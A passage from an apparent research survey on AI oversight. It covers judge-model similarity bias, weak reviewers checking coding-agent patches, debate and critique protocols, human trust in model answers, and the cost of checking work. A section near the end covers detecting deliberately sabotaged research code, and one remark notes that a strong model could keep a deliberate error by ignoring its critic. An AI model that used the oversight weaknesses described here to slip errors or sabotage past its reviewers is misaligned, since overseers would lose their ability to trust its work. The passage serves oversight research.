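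Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how far two models agree beyond what their accuracies predict. An earlier version of the measure, error consistency, is easy to calculate for this example. If the mistakes were independent, A and B would both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of questions. Error consistency is the excess agreement as a share of the largest possible excess:

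$$\frac{0.86 - 0.74}{1 - 0.74} \approx 0.46$$

for the shared mistakes, and 0 for the independent ones. The version that Goel and colleagues use also takes account of how confident the models are, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Nine judge models marked free-text answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own. Similar models were often more accurate, which explains part of the difference, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 between similarity and marks remained for every judge after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Avoiding judges from the same family as the model being marked isn't a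 complete solution, because judges also favored similar models from other families.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more accurate models overlap more, even when different companies developed them. They compared each model with others of similar accuracy, so the result is evidence about strong models checking their peers, not about whether a weak model's mistakes increasingly resemble a strong one's. A weaker verifier that makes different mistakes from the stronger model could in principle be more useful than its accuracy suggests. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the trend may not hold for newer ones.

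### Judging work that has no settled answer

Everything so far assumes that someone knows which solutions are right, but nobody does for many research decisions, including which project to pursue. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic explains in its post on the benchmark that researchers have to use human judgment in place of a known answer in such cases, even though experts often disagree.

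Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers rated each proposal, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Their first judgments agreed with each other only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Agreement was 68% among judgments that a researcher still held with strong confidence after the discussion.

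The benchmark keeps 92 pairs in which one such confident researcher scored the proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal about 77% of the time, which Baig and colleagues use as their estimate of expert accuracy. The models' accuracy ranged from 41% to 60%. Claude Fable 5 was the most accurate and the only one clearly above chance, though not by much. Its accuracy rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the maximum.

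A gap in ability between author and judge doesn't explain these low scores, since most of the judges were newer than the model that wrote the proposals. One cause was the order of the proposals. Swapping two of them changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Another was that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

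Unlike a low catch rate on olympiad proofs, a low score here shows that a model's preferences differ from those of a small group of researchers, who may be wrong. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and objected that neither they nor the models had put in enough effort to form a considered opinion.

With 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the lowest result, 41%, is not evidence that a model judges worse than chance. The results suggest that, as of August 2026, the rapid progress on problems with checkable answers had not carried over to this kind of judgment.

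## Does a weak reviewer need more capability or better evidence?

A model checking mathematics usually has only the written solution to go on, so its verdict depends heavily on its own ability. A model reviewing code can also use the results of running the code. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo and colleagues tested how much this helps by giving the same reviewer different evidence.

They collected 411 traces, each recording a coding agent's patch, steps, command output and sometimes a closing summary for one task. The tasks are real issues from open-source projects, taken from the SWE-bench family of benchmarks. A patch counts as correct if it passes two kinds of official tests: those that fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, and regression tests, which should pass both before and after the fix.

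| Agent and tasks | Correct | Omission | Broke something else | No code change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Python | 53 | 76 | 9 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Python | 15 | 33 | 1 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4, nine other languages | 38 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Python | 23 | 0 | 0 | 97 |

Only 119 of the 411 traces contain a faulty patch. Another 163 contain no code change, so a one-line script could reject them.

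The agents also worked under tight limits, with at most 12 turns per task, and GPT-5.4 solved only 34% of its Python tasks. The top 30 public entries on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that engineers had screened, solved between 71% and 79% (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*). The two sets of tasks differ, but GPT-5.4 was probably working well below its ability, so its mistakes may not resemble the ones it would make with more time.

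Another 101 controlled cases include 37 correct reference patches, 34 patches from which the researchers deleted one necessary piece, and 30 pilot cases. The six reviewers ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1. In the main comparisons, each reviewer voted five times on each case and the majority vote was its verdict, with ties counted as "uncertain".

### One patch, four kinds of evidence

The Django patch from the start of this report, whose guard wrongly admits the integer 1, shows how the evidence can change a verdict.

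| What the reviewer received with the issue | Verdict on the faulty patch |
|---|---|
| The patch alone | Accept |
| The full trace | Uncertain |
| Organised but unchecked notes | Reject |
| The official test result | Reject |

Guo and colleagues report the individual votes of Llama-3.1-8B for three of these conditions, all except the full trace, and all five votes agreed each time.

The notes come from software that lists the changed code, the requirements in the issue and possible problems, without checking any of them. In this case they included a remark that the guard's test "can be surprising for 0/1", which is the fault. They also included warnings that the patch changed a test file and that the agent's own tests had not run.

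The second kind of warning also appears on correct patches. For a correct fix to a PHP formatting tool, the notes flagged a change partly because it contained words from the issue, such as "array" and "echo". Llama was right to reject the Django patch, but possibly for reasons that would also lead it to reject correct patches.

### Unchecked notes raise catches and false alarms together

Reviewers who saw only the patch raised almost no false alarms because they accepted almost everything. Seeing the full trace wasn't much better. It did not give any of the six reviewers their best balance of catches and false alarms, and Qwen-2.5-32B caught only 17% of omissions with it.

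The main comparison uses 122 of GPT-5.4's Python traces, 90 defective and 32 correct. Guo and colleagues made their design choices on a separate set of 32 Django traces.

| Reviewer | Catch rate, notes | False-alarm rate, notes | Catch rate, official results | False-alarm rate, official results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
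| Qwen-2.5-72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

With the notes, no reviewer's catch rate is more than 10 percentage points above its false-alarm rate, and Llama's catch rate is below its false-alarm rate. The reviewers differ mainly in how readily they reject patches, and hardly at all in how well they tell bad patches from good ones.

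The notes had a similar effect on the 61 correct patches in the second pair of trace sets (GPT-5.4 in other languages and Claude Sonnet 5). Three reviewers accepted only 12, 5 and 7 of them. Llama mostly rejected them, while GPT-4.1 labeled 40 of them "uncertain".

A correct, specific hint helps much more than ordinary notes. In 15 of the controlled cases, the researchers had deleted a branch of the program, but the code could still run. With ordinary notes, GPT-4.1 caught 53% of these omissions and Llama caught 7%. Both models caught all 15 when the notes specified the missing piece. Adding an empty section in the same format did not produce this gain.

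This shows that Llama could act on a correct hint, but not that it could tell whether a hint was correct. All 15 patches were defective, so a reviewer that believed whatever the notes claimed would also have scored 100%. Llama's high false-alarm rate on real patches suggests that it often believes the notes.

### Does a larger reviewer do better?

Guo and colleagues conclude that model size did not consistently predict review quality. They cite Qwen3-235B's low catch rate with unchecked notes, but that may only reflect a tendency not to reject.

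The catch rate minus the false-alarm rate is between 7 and 10 points for GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-235B and GPT-4.1, and between −5 and +3 points for the three smaller models. This weakly suggests that more capable reviewers do a little better. But with 32 correct patches, the 95% margin on a false-alarm rate near 50% is about 17 points either way, so the data don't establish whether size helps.

Comparing these six models would not isolate the effect of size, even with many more patches, because they come from different developers and differ in training data, age and design. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B use only a small part of their parameters for each token, Qwen-2.5-32B is a version specialised for code, and OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.1. A cleaner test would compare several sizes of one model family, trained in the same way and given the same evidence. Guo and colleagues describe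 their comparison as observational.

Asking the same reviewer for more votes didn't help much either. Going from five votes to eleven changed the share of correct decisions by one to three points on average. In a related approach, *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose among patches by three newer models on SWE-bench Verified. The chosen patches solved 78.2% of the tasks, compared with 76.8% for the best of the three models alone. Choosing a working patch whenever there was one would have solved 84.4%.

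### What do the perfect scores show?

GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 classified all 122 traces correctly when they had the official test results. But the official tests also define which patches count as correct, so a short script could score 100% by reading the two lines in the evidence that state whether each kind of official test passed. The published prompt also tells the reviewer to reject if relevant tests failed, and to accept if they passed and nothing else is clearly wrong.

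Guo and colleagues therefore call the result an upper bound, meaning the performance a reviewer could reach with a decisive check. It shows that most of these reviewers can follow such a check, but not that they would know which check to run or could weigh partial or conflicting results. An overseer who had the official tests would also have little need for a reviewer.

The evidence for the PHP fix showed that both kinds of test had passed, yet Llama voted five times to reject it. In most of those votes, it quoted a line that reported a pass and treated it as proof of failure. The issue describes in detail how the old code failed, and Llama seems to have confused that description with the test result. It wrongly rejected 10 of the 61 correct patches in this way.

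Qwen-2.5-72B, a much larger model, did worse. Guo and colleagues examined 198 of its wrong rejections and found that 173 contradicted the evidence they cited. Even when explicitly told to treat the official result as decisive, the model still rejected 40 of 53 correct patches.

Extra text can also make it harder for a reviewer to use a clear result. On the 32 design traces, the researchers chose for each reviewer whether to keep the unchecked warnings next to the official results, and four of the six did better without them. They advise letting software act on clear results directly and sending a model only the unresolved cases.

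### When can a check settle the question?

Guo and colleagues call a disputed requirement groundable if the reviewer can use an independent check to determine whether it holds. The claim that the Django guard rejects the integer 1 is groundable, because running one line of Python settles it. The broader claim that the guard rejects *every* value that isn't a boolean is only partly groundable, because tests can refute it but not confirm it.

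A check can also settle a different question from the one in dispute, as in the Django example. The contributor who reported the issue behind the task, Django's *Prevent using __isnull lookup with non-boolean value*, proposed raising an error. The maintainers later decided to issue a warning first and introduce the error in a future version, and Django (2020) lists the change as a deprecation in its release notes. The official test, which Debian hosts in its copy of Django's source code, therefore checks for a deprecation warning with specific wording.

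GPT-5.4's patch is faulty, but the failed test is not evidence of that fault, because a patch that correctly raised an error for the integer 1 would also fail it. One maintainer's first suggestion in the discussion, which checks the value's type and raises an error, would have failed too.

Such mismatches are common in this benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected working solutions.

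Aggarwal and Hu used two language models to look for the same problem across all 500 tasks and flagged 23% of them. When they loosened the flagged requirements and reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the fix, 61% passed. Some of those patches may still be wrong, since 29% of comparable patches also passed when the researchers loosened tests that neither model had flagged.

Official tests also pass some incorrect patches. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified. These rejected about 20% of the patches from 30 leading agents that the original tests had accepted. *SWE-Proof* (2026) offers formal specifications and proofs for the same 500 tasks, which could provide better labels.

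The official tests contain errors, so a reviewer that agrees with them on every trace has reproduced those errors. "100% correct" here means only that every verdict matched the tests. This doesn't undermine the finding that clear evidence changes verdicts.

### Can software produce the evidence?

To find out how much of the upper bound is achievable without official tests, Guo and colleagues built a sequence of checks that stops at the first verdict:

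1. If the patch changes no code, reject it.
2. Analyse the code without running it. If the patch has introduced an error, such as using a name that nothing defines, reject it.
3. Have Gemini 2.5 Pro write a test from the issue and the patch, with up to three attempts. Run the test on the unpatched code and discard it unless it fails because the requested behaviour is missing. Then run it on the patched code. Reject the patch if the test still fails, and accept it if the test passes.
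4. If there is still no verdict, give the case to Llama-3.1-8B, which votes five times and may answer "uncertain".

The second step counts only errors that the patch caused. Without that restriction, it would have rejected two correct patches in the design set because of errors that were already in the code.

The generated test must first fail on the unpatched code because a test that passes there can't detect whether the patch fixed anything. In one Django task, some uploaded files received more restrictive permissions than others. The generated test failed on the unpatched code because a file had permissions 0600 instead of 0644. It passed on the patched code, and the sequence correctly accepted the patch.

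On the 121 held-out traces that could be scored, coverage was 89%, risk 33%, the catch rate 76% and the false-alarm rate 66%. The published rates imply the following counts.

| | Rejected | Accepted | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 defective traces | 68 | 15 | 6 |
| 32 correct traces | 21 | 4 | 7 |

These results are worse on both measures than rejecting all 121 traces, which would have had a risk of 26% at full coverage. Only 4 of the 19 accepted patches (21%) were correct, slightly below the 26% expected from picking patches at random. On the 59 Gemini traces, risk was 26% at 86% coverage, about the same risk as rejecting everything.

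Guo and colleagues describe the system as a stress test, not a reliable reviewer. Its advantage over the other deployable methods they tried was deciding more cases. On cases that both it and a reviewer with unchecked notes decided, their accuracy did not differ significantly.

The first three steps decided only 36 of the 121 traces, and about 15 of those contained no code. The other 85 went to Llama, which produced 19 of the 21 false alarms. Most of the system's verdicts therefore came from a weak reviewer without a decisive check, which the earlier steps were meant to avoid.

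### How much is a generated test worth?

When a generated test still failed on the patched code, the patch was defective 82% of the time. When the test passed, the patch was correct only 30% of the time. Guo and colleagues conclude that a failed test can support rejecting a patch, but one passing test can't establish that the patch is correct.

The tests look even weaker when compared with the base rate, because about 70% of the held-out traces that contain code are defective. A failed test raised the probability of a defect from about 70% to 82%, and a passed test left it unchanged. The published totals imply that these results come from only 11 failed tests and 10 passed ones, so both are very uncertain.

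Wrong labels could easily affect such small numbers. Guo and colleagues give a Django task as an example of a generated test that checks too little, since GPT-5.4's patch passed that test but failed the official ones. Aggarwal and Hu flagged the same task because its official tests include a dictionary that can't be stored in the format the issue is about. When they removed that case, all 20 of the failed patches they reran passed. The generated test may therefore have been right to pass GPT-5.4's patch.

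Better use of the existing tools didn't close the gap. Rerunning 18 failed generated tests in more faithful copies of the projects' environments produced no new verdicts, because the tests were faulty. Tests written without seeing the patch did worse.

Letting the reviewer gather its own evidence gave mixed results. GPT-4.1, with tools for searching and running code, decided about half of a sample of 60 traces. Its risk was lower than the sequence's on the same samples (36% against 46% for GPT-5.4's traces, and 11% against 33% for Gemini's), but it left many more cases undecided. It also used 58 to 84 times as many input tokens, not counting those spent on generating tests. It averaged fewer than one tool command per trace, so this was far from a full test of a reviewer that gathers its own evidence.

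### Better evidence also takes capability

Besides the weak model, the sequence relies on Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the tests. On the Gemini traces, the same model wrote both the patches and the tests, so a misunderstanding of the issue could affect both. Guo and colleagues chose a separate test writer to avoid such shared blind spots, but the test writer differs from the patch writer only on GPT-5.4's traces.

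Newer models are much better at writing programs that accept or reject solutions. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on this, using 222 agent tasks, including 47 from SWE-bench Verified. The score is balanced accuracy, rescaled so that a program that always gives the same verdict scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 14, the second-lowest result, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62, the highest.

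Guo and colleagues' sequence would probably work better if a current model wrote the tests. The size of the improvement is hard to predict, because the programs in *VerifierBench* have to check many different solutions, whereas a generated test has to check only one patch. Any improvement would come from using a more capable model to produce the evidence, and the final reviewer could stay as weak as before.

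Every model Yin and colleagues tested was better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Even GPT-6 Astra's programs accepted only 67% of valid solutions. One program rejected correct fixes to the plotting library Matplotlib because they changed files in a folder the program wrongly treated as off limits.

Most of the false rejections in the analysed records came from programs that rejected every solution to a task. Requiring a generated test to fail on the unpatched code can't filter out these errors, because a test that rejects everything also fails on that code and so meets the requirement. Detecting them requires a solution already known to be correct, which a reviewer of new work doesn't have.

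## Do debate and critique help a weaker judge?

A weak code reviewer caught every omission when Guo and colleagues told it exactly which piece of a patch was missing. An overseer rarely has such a hint, but a second strong model might be able to supply one.

In a debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them. In a consultancy, a single model, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge can question the consultant. The experimenter usually assigns the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. In an open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. In critique, a model looks for flaws in finished work.

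Consultancy, debate and critique could each reduce what the judge has to inspect. A consultant can direct the judge to the relevant evidence, but it has no reason to mention evidence against its own answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a judge with a consultant, and that judges in human consultancies often went wrong because the consultant obscured the evidence. An opposing debater or a critic has a reason to look for the weakest step, and the judge can then check that step instead of the whole argument.

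*When does debate help a weak judge?* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describes a program that had to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*, or report that no such tree exists. (A node's subtree is the node itself and everything below it.) The program reported failure only if *s* was smaller than *n*. A judge working alone retraced the sample inputs and accepted the program. A critic then pointed out that the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1. With three nodes, the root's subtree has size 3 and the other two have size at least 1, so the sum is at least 5, but the program would try to build a tree with a sum of 3. The judge checked this case and rejected the program, so it only had to confirm the flaw rather than find it.

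### Early results depended on hidden text

Kenton and colleagues tested debate and consultancy on nine tasks, mostly with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater or consultant. In three tasks, the judge could not see the article that contained the answer. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

Judges were more accurate with debate than with an assigned consultant on all nine tasks. When the article was hidden from the judge, debate also did better than having the judge answer alone, but no better than giving the judge the article. On the other tasks, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. Debate therefore helped most clearly by passing on text the judge lacked, and this is less useful to an overseer who has all the work but can't follow it.

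Consultancy is also a weak baseline when the consultant is assigned its answer. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always accepts its answer scores 50%. If the consultant chose its own answers and were right 80% of the time, the same judge would score 80%.

Kenton and colleagues therefore also tested open versions, in which the model chose which answer to defend. In open consultancy, judges were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. When an opponent argued for the other answer, judges did slightly worse if the first debater had chosen correctly and much better if it had not. This is better evidence for debate, because the opponent helped judges resist wrong answers that a model had chosen.

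### Adding a critic on code and logic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on tasks where the judge has all the information. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must find the rule behind a set of coloured grids. A strong model, the proposer, solved the problem and defended its answer. In the debates, a copy of the same model acted as critic and could agree or disagree, so neither model had to argue against its own assessment. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct.

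The score is macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 for identifying correct answers and its F1 for identifying wrong ones. The table gives the gains, in percentage points with 95% intervals, of full debate over open consultancy and of the critic's opening statement over the answer alone.

| Strong model / judge | Tasks | Problems each solves alone | Gain from full debate | Gain from critic's opening |
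|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | +18.5 (14.6 to 22.5) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% / 13% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | +17.7 (7.4 to 27.9) |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% / 29% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | +14.0 (3.6 to 24.0) |
| GPT-OSS-120B / GPT-OSS-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | −1.6 (−3.9 to 0.8) |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | +2.3 (−1.0 to 5.7) |

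Debate clearly helped three of the five judges. Gains of more than about 3 to 5 points are unlikely for the other two, though smaller ones are possible. Gemini 3 Flash's result is the most encouraging for weak oversight, because the model could solve only one puzzle in eight but still benefited from the critic.

Elasky and colleagues say the benefit is mainly that judges stop accepting wrong answers. That fits two of the three successful pairs. The critic's opening raised the catch rate by 35 percentage points for Qwen3.5-35B and by about 20 for Gemini 3 Flash, without raising false alarms. Opus 4.5, however, tended to reject correct answers on its own. The critic lowered Opus's false-alarm rate by 33 points but also lowered its catch rate by 8.5 points.

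Having more text to read doesn't explain the gains on code. When Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two independent consultants instead of one, Qwen3.5-35B's score hardly changed and Qwen3-4B's fell by 5.6 points.

### When does a critic have something to add?

All five critics were better at checking answers than at producing them, so this can't explain why only three of the five judges improved. A better predictor is whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two pairs with no gain, the critic and the judge were about equally good at this.

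Judges in those two pairs also did less checking once a critic was present. Elasky and colleagues reviewed a sample of correct verdicts and found that GPT-OSS-20B had worked through the problem itself in 82% of them after a consultancy, 31% after a debate, and 16% when it saw only the critic's opening. The three judges that benefited worked through the problem themselves in at least 78% of cases in every format. In one failure, a critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong output for *n* = 0. GPT-OSS-20B replied with a table of checks, wrongly claimed that the code had a special case for zero, and accepted the answer.

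It's hard to say which of these conditions matters more, because both were missing in the same two pairs, and carefully checking the critic's claims may not raise the score much if the critic knows no more than the judge. Five pairs are also very few for finding a general rule.

The size of the gain depends heavily on how well the judge does alone. Elasky and colleagues reran the verdicts on Qwen3.5-122B's code with a simpler prompt and with a judge as large as the proposer. The table gives macro-F1 as a percentage.

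| Judge and prompt | Answer only | Consultancy | Critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 74.6 | 77.4 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 80.1 | 80.5 | 84.7 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 78.8 | 82.0 | 84.6 | 83.9 |

Scores with a critic are nearly constant, while scores without one range from 66 to 82. About half of the original 14-point gain came from a prompt that made the smaller judge too sceptical of correct answers. With the simpler prompt, the gain from full debate was 7.3 points, which is probably the better estimate for this pair.

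The constant scores make it unclear how much the judge contributes. In the successful pairs, judges who saw a critic scored within three points of the critic, so someone who trusted the critic could skip the judge and use the critic's verdict directly. A judge is needed because a strong critic may be wrong or may be trying to mislead, but no critic in these experiments was told to mislead. The experiments show that a weaker judge can use an honest second opinion from a stronger model, which is easier than supervising a model that may be dishonest.

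### Do longer exchanges buy accuracy?

There is little evidence that the exchanges after the opening statements help the judge. The three judges that benefited from debate reached the same verdict from the full debate as from the opening statements alone in 94% to 99% of cases. Kenton and colleagues also found that changing the number of turns had little effect. In preliminary tests, Elasky and colleagues found no significant benefit from letting the judge ask questions.

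Further debate can also make a verdict worse. Elasky and colleagues looked at cases where the proposer and critic agreed that a program was correct, but the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, accepted it after the opening statement and then rejected it after the full debate. The judge had often made up a counterexample, sometimes with arithmetic mistakes, and used it to overrule the proposer and critic.

An overseer with limited time therefore seems better off with one independent critique, at least on code and puzzles. Later speeches may still be useful for training, because a debater trained against rebuttals might learn to avoid weak arguments. Neither study trained its debaters, so neither tested this.

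### Do people benefit more than models?

All the judges so far were models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave similar debates to people and models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing claims about ten scientific and technological developments, speaking three times each in at most 100 words. Each judge chose between the two claims before and after reading the debate. The researchers balanced the human groups so that about half the participants started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

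Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with an assigned consultant. The rise with debate is statistically significant, but the group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so its score would probably have risen even if everyone had guessed again at random. The percentages imply 92 participants in the debate group, which gives the final 57.6% a margin of error of about ten points either way, a range that includes 50%. The final nine-point difference between debate and consultancy is also too small to be reliable with groups of this size.

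People's confidence partly predicted their accuracy. Among those who had read a debate, accuracy was 61% overall and 75% for the 28% who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Accepting only these confident verdicts would therefore reduce the error rate from 39% to 25%, but leave nearly three-quarters of the cases undecided.

Results for model judges were mixed. When the judges were given no instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79% (not a significant change), and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Gemma usually chose the right claim before reading a good argument for each side, but did no better than guessing afterward.

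The contrast between people and models in the paper's title may partly reflect these starting points. The larger models already answered most questions correctly without debate, so debate could fix few errors but could still lead them to change a correct answer. A fairer comparison would use questions that people and models answer equally well without debate.

Group discussion after the debate didn't help people either, with accuracy at 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards.

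### Looking for sabotage in research code

Programming problems have tests that settle whether an answer is right. Debate would be more valuable where no such test exists, such as in checking research that an AI may have deliberately sabotaged. The research note *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) describes a November trial of debate on a benchmark in which a judge sees either genuine research code or a subtly sabotaged version.

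Debate gave little or no improvement over a single judge. The researchers also ran many agents in parallel, each investigating one narrow way the code might have been sabotaged. Together, the agents scored about 0.09 higher than the single judge on AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen sabotaged project looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. This result justifies a larger test, but the difference is within noise, so it doesn't yet show that the method is better.

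If the advantage is real, it would fit the other results in this section. In the tree example, the critic helped by turning a broad question into one the judge could answer by working through a single case. Narrow investigations do the same without an opponent. But many agents can also read far more code than one judge, so a fair comparison would give the single judge the same total budget.

Debaters may also have had less checkable evidence to cite on this benchmark. A commenter on the LessWrong post *research sabotage in ml codebases* noted that it can be hard to tell whether an odd choice in an experiment's design is sabotage or just a design decision. A critic can point to the odd choice, but the judge has no check like tracing *n* = 3 to find out who is right.

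### When the weak model is the critic

The critics discussed so far were strong models that helped a weak judge. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a weak model as the critic instead. The strong model answers a question, the weak model comments on the answer, and the strong model revises it. The comment can be as general as a suggestion to check a boundary case, so the weak model doesn't need to know the solution.

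The table shows the share of questions answered correctly in one attempt and the share answered correctly at least once in 16 attempts. GPQA Diamond is a subset of GPQA, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and AIME is a mathematics competition.

| Strong model / critic | Test | One attempt: alone → with critic | Any of 16: alone → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-14B / Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | GPQA Diamond | 50.5% → 52.0% | 83.8% → 90.4% |
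| Phi-4-14B / Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | IFEval | 61.6% → 72.1% | 77.8% → 90.8% |
| Qwen3-8B / Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% → 75.0% | 86.7% → 90.0% |

Some of this improvement probably comes from giving the strong model a second try, and the comparison has no condition in which it revises without a critique. On IFEval, Jin and colleagues also reused bad critiques, selecting ones that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one where possible. The strong model still succeeded in at least one of 16 attempts on 88.0% of the questions, compared with 77.8% when it had no chance to revise. Most of the gain on that test therefore doesn't seem to depend on good advice. On GPQA Diamond, the same kind of bad critique removed the whole gain, so the content mattered more there. On AIME, the gain with one attempt was two of 60 problems.

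Even a large improvement of this kind doesn't verify individual answers. After revision, Qwen3-8B answers 75% of the AIME problems correctly, but the overseer still doesn't know which 25% are wrong. The figures for 16 attempts have the same limitation, because someone has to recognise the correct attempt. The strong model also controls the revision, so it could keep a deliberate error by ignoring the critic.

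Jin and colleagues then train the strong model on useful critiques, keeping a critique only if the revised answer is correct. Selecting the training data therefore requires an answer key or some other reliable check, which an overseer of stronger models often lacks.

### When trusting the model looks like oversight

An overseer can also appear successful without checking anything. Recchia and colleagues suspected this of participants in Bowman and colleagues' study, who may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest.

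Suppose a model answers 75 of 100 two-option questions correctly, and its errors are spread evenly over the questions whose answers the overseer knows and those it doesn't.

| | Overseer knows 40 answers | Knows 20 | Knows none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer alone, guessing the rest | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Model alone | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Overseer and model together | 85% | 80% | 75% |
| Share of the model's errors corrected | 40% | 20% | 0% |

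In the first column, the overseer corrects only 10 of the model's 25 errors, all on questions where it needed no help, and accepts the other 15. The pair still does better than either one alone. As the questions get harder, the share of errors the overseer corrects falls to zero, but the pair's accuracy falls by only ten points. With a better model, the problem would be even harder to see from joint accuracy. If the model got 96% right and the overseer knew nothing, their joint accuracy would be 96% with no checking.

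In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, people with a model's help were no more accurate than the model alone, which scored 75%. Those who only chatted with it scored 69%, which is significantly worse, and those who first read its arguments for both answers scored 73%, which is not significantly different. An earlier version of the study reports that seeing both arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, as debate is supposed to do, but the effect wasn't large enough to make consulting the model better than accepting its answer.

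In the main experiment, which gave people much more time, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online, or about 16 hours each. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions for what to investigate. Participants scored 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them, so neither group did better than it would have by accepting all of GPT-4's answers.

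After looking for evidence, participants moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, but on average they still became more confident in its wrong answers. Many showed a form of confirmation bias, taking the failure to find a contradiction as confirmation. Someone who doesn't know the subject will often miss a contradiction that exists. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

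## Is checking cheaper than producing the work?

In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, people spent about 20 minutes checking each answer, which GPT-4 had presumably written in seconds. Even if checking takes less ability than solving, it can take far more time or money. A simple ratio compares the two:

$$\text{checking ratio} = \frac{\text{cost of checking the work}}{\text{cost of producing it}}$$

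Checking takes less effort than producing the work if the ratio of checking effort to production effort is below 1. Any unit of effort works if it is used for both.

Deciding what to count toward production and checking is harder. Production should include failed attempts and discarded drafts, since someone pays for them. Checking should include everything needed to reach a verdict, such as reading the work, searching for evidence, writing and running tests, and the time people spend investigating false alarms. Few studies count all of this.

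The ratio can also depend on which steps count as checking. In *VADE*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI agents that writes analysis tasks in fields such as finance and law, each with a reference analysis that contains the answer. They report that verification uses 34% of the system's tokens and finding and selecting the tasks uses 28%, a ratio of about 1.2. But the verification figure includes building the reference analysis, which could just as well count as production.

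The ratio of checking cost to production cost limits how much checked work a budget can buy. *NOVA* (2026) gives the number of items a budget $B$ covers as $B/(g+v)$, rounded down, where each item costs $g$ to produce and $v$ to check. At a ratio of 12, checking takes 92% of the money, so cheaper production would hardly increase the number of checked items.

### Why some ratios exceed 100

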